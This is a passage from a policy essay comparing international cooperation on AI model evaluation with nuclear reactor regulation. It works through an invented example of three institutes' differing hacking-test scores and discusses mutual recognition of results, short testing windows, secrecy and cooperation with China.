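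Agreement on acceptable risk would be much harder, and MDEP's members had the same difficulty with their safety goals. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that governments name similar kinds of tests but differ on whether they state thresholds. Of the 136 provisions it examines, 90 involve self-assessment and only 30 allow for an independent third party, with some offering both.

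A common position could also fail because of politics. An institute that depends on American companies for access may hesitate to criticise one of them in public, and a text that every member can sign may be too vague to use.

### Three scores for one model

Comparing results should be easier for AI institutes than it was for reactor regulators. Suppose three institutes give the same model 400 hacking tasks. It solves 60% of them for Institute A, 42% for Institute B and 27% for Institute C. All numbers in this example are invented.

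The gap could have four main causes:

- **Model version.** C tested an earlier version than A and B did.
- **Test data.** Some of the tasks that B and C used had missing files.
- **Method.** The institutes gave the model different tools and had different rules for counting a success.
- **Effort.** A allowed more attempts and spent longer improving its instructions to the model.

To separate these causes, B and C repeat their tests, adopting A's conditions one at a time and keeping each change.

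| Conditions | Institute B's score | Institute C's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 42% | 27% |
| Same model version as A | 42% | 33% |
| Same tasks as well | 46% | 36% |
| Same method as well | 43% | 45% |
| Same effort as well | 59% | 58% |

Of C's original 33-point gap, 6 points came from the model version, 3 from the test data, 9 from the method and 13 from effort, while 2 remain unexplained. B's score fell by 3 points when B adopted A's method, so B's own method must have given higher scores. Comparing only the original scores would have hidden this.

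Effort can have a large effect because models often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The smaller differences in the table may be luck. If the 400 tasks are a random sample, the standard error of a 60% score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

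So score differences of 3 or 4 points mean little without repeated runs. The order of the improvements can also affect how much each one appears to add. If C had increased its effort before improving its tools, effort might have added only 7 points and the tools 15. The total would still be 22 points, but C would have drawn a different conclusion about which mattered more.

The right response depends on the cause of the gap. If the institutes tested different versions of the model, they should ask the company which one it plans to release. Faulty tasks need to be fixed, and if the methods differ, someone has to choose a scoring rule. A difference in effort may be legitimate because, according to UK AISI, the network's members agree that testers should set the level of effort to suit the purpose of the test.

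For a dangerous capability, the highest score usually deserves the most weight. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes, tests can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A's score shows that the model can solve 60% of the tasks, while C's may show only that C did not try hard enough. However, a model may have seen the answers during training, so the institutes should read records of the successful attempts before they trust the score.

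Suppose a government looks more closely at any model that solves over half the tasks. Only A's original result would have led to a closer look, but under matching conditions all three results would.

MDEP's specialists could not rerun the EPR's risk calculations with different settings, because they lacked many of the documents and computer models behind them. An AI institute can change a setting and rerun its test, and the network's pilot exercise in 2024 showed that this can explain most of a gap between scores. But the original version of the AI model has to remain available, because if the company withdraws access after the first round, the institutes will have no way to find out why their three scores differ.

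### Accepting a test done elsewhere

Vogtle skipped nine tests because its reactors were close copies of those in China. Two copies of an AI model can be exactly the same, so the case for accepting another institute's result is even stronger. A test of what information a model can give about making a pathogen should not need to be repeated in every country.

Other test results do not transfer as well, because safeguards may work in one language and fail in another, a company may offer different tools in different countries, and local law can change which answer is right. These tests are more like the workmanship checks that each reactor must still undergo.

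Five conditions, adapted from MDEP's rules on first-plant-only tests, seem reasonable for AI:

- The version for release and its safeguards match what the first institute tested, or the company explains every difference.
- The second institute can read the records of the test as well as the score.
- It can watch the test or repeat a sample of it.
- The company and the first institute disclose any unexpected behaviour, even if the overall result was good.
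- The second institute stops relying on the result when the company makes a change that might affect it.

Thurnherr and colleagues list mutual recognition of test results as an option for UK AISI and the EU's AI Office, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that harmonised testing would spare companies repeated evaluations. Scale AI, a private testing company, announced in *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* that developers would be able to test a model once and, if they wished, share the results with a network of institutes. This would save time, but a private tester may not want to upset companies that bring it business, and a developer free to choose whether to share could withhold a bad result.

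Mutual recognition also has a drawback, which Thurnherr calls a research "monoculture". If every institute relies on one test, faults in that test may go unnoticed, as some faults in the AP1000 design probably would have without a separate British review. A sensible compromise would be for institutes to share routine tests but have at least two independently examine the most dangerous capabilities.

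### Weeks instead of months

The EPR regulators published their joint statement on control systems about 22 months after their specialists first met. An AI institute may have a few weeks with an unreleased model, and the American framework allows at most 30 days. The institute has to do much more than run the tests in that time. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls for enough time to check the quality of the results and report to the company before release, and for regular discussions with the company's experts before and during testing.

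A process as slow as the nuclear one would be useless for frontier AI models, but only part of the 22 months was spent on analysis, and most of the delay would be avoidable for AI. Before a model arrives, the institutes could agree on confidentiality, scoring rules, the division of work and what to do if their scores disagree. In 30 days, they might have time to run their tests and investigate one or two unexpected results, but not to negotiate the wording of a long common position.

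A late finding is also more useful for AI than for reactors. Changing a plant's control systems after it is built is slow and expensive, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it or add safeguards within days. This does not help with open models, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Updates and the missing unit of risk

Companies often change a model after release or connect it to new tools that make it more capable, so a test result that was accurate at first can become misleading. Reactor designs also changed, and regulators reviewed the amendments. AI institutes could ask companies to report important updates and then repeat a small set of tests. If the scores changed by more than chance would explain, the institutes could repeat the remaining tests. This depends on companies reporting honestly, which an institute without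 legal powers cannot require.

AI also lacks an agreed measure like core damage frequency. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says that AI has no "common measuring stick", whereas nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories with required safeguards. The proposal would give American agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

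Core damage frequency gave regulators a common structure for finding where their EPR estimates differed, although it did not make the totals fully comparable.

AI testers do not have that structure yet. A hacking score of 60% is not a probability of disaster. A very simple calculation of the added harm would look like this:

added harm per year = attempts per year × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm per success

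Most tests give some information about the chance of success with the model's help, but only on artificial tasks. Some testers compare people who have the model's help with people who do not, which gives a better estimate of the difference the model makes. Estimates of how many people will try, and how much damage they will do, are largely guesswork. Institutes could still compare their assumptions term by term, as the reactor specialists did. That would probably be more useful now than trying to agree on a single risk figure.

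### Secrecy and the rivalry with China

Governments have good reasons to keep some AI tests secret. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that tests for chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities involve sensitive security information that could leak to a partner, and that some safety research makes models more capable. CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* reports that the American framework for testing hacking abilities includes a classified benchmark and a government-set threshold. A foreign institute that could not see the benchmark could not tell whether its own results agreed.

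China's early membership of MDEP shows that rivals can cooperate on the safety of an advanced technology, though the conditions were unusually good. China was buying French and American reactors, so Areva and Westinghouse had reason to explain their designs to the Chinese regulator. China also finished its units first, which gave it test results that other countries wanted. The American and Chinese governments have no comparable reason to show each other their companies' unreleased AI models.

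History suggests starting with something less sensitive. Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with China and with the Soviet Union and Russia, described by Hatz, found that complex technologies required more trust because explaining them exposed more secrets. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that a group including China could work on plans for responding to incidents. Another good subject would be definitions of an incident, which Thurnherr considers safe to share. Chinese and Western institutes could also run the same harmless test on an open model and compare their methods. These steps would reveal little about the most advanced models but would give the two sides some practice working together before an emergency.

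### A broad forum or a small group

The same 2024 paper rates a possible group of like-minded countries, those that signed a declaration at the Seoul AI summit, high for expertise and speed of response but low for legitimacy. If China is added, the paper rates the group medium for both legitimacy and speed of response.

The existing network does not include China. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" because the United States has withdrawn from joint testing commitments. That may be too harsh, since UK AISI still listed the United States as a member after the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul. But the network's main work since its last joint exercise has been agreeing on guidance, which requires much less trust than sharing an unreleased model.

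A small group suits the more sensitive work. Officials from the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators said that mutual trust took time to build but that sharing technical information had helped speed up their assessments, according to World Nuclear News' *Canada-US-UK regulatory cooperation*. Two or three AI institutes could share results before a model's release and divide the tests between them. The wider network could develop methods and receive findings after release.

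The difficulty is deciding who should belong. The United States and Britain are the obvious pair, since they have already tested unreleased models together. But the US government has reportedly interrupted Britain's access to new models once already, so Britain would take a risk by giving up tests it could run itself.

Britain and the EU might complement each other. When Thurnherr and colleagues wrote in March 2025, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had not evaluated any, but the AI Office had legal powers that UK AISI lacked. Companies might object to the pairing, because information they had given UK AISI voluntarily could reach a regulator able to investigate them. An agreement would have to specify what UK AISI could pass on and whether the AI Office could use it as evidence. If the AI Office could, companies might share less with UK AISI.

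A small group also leaves most countries dependent on tests run by others. Adan and colleagues argue that an independent evaluator needs freedom of judgement, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and resources that last beyond one project. A country that only receives finished results is not guaranteed any of these. *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* identifies limited diversity of evaluators and poor allocation of effort as separate problems, and a small group could easily improve allocation while reducing diversity. To avoid this, its members could invite staff from other institutes to observe their tests, as the British nuclear regulator does with its design reviews. After release, they could also share enough of the test for another institute to repeat it independently.
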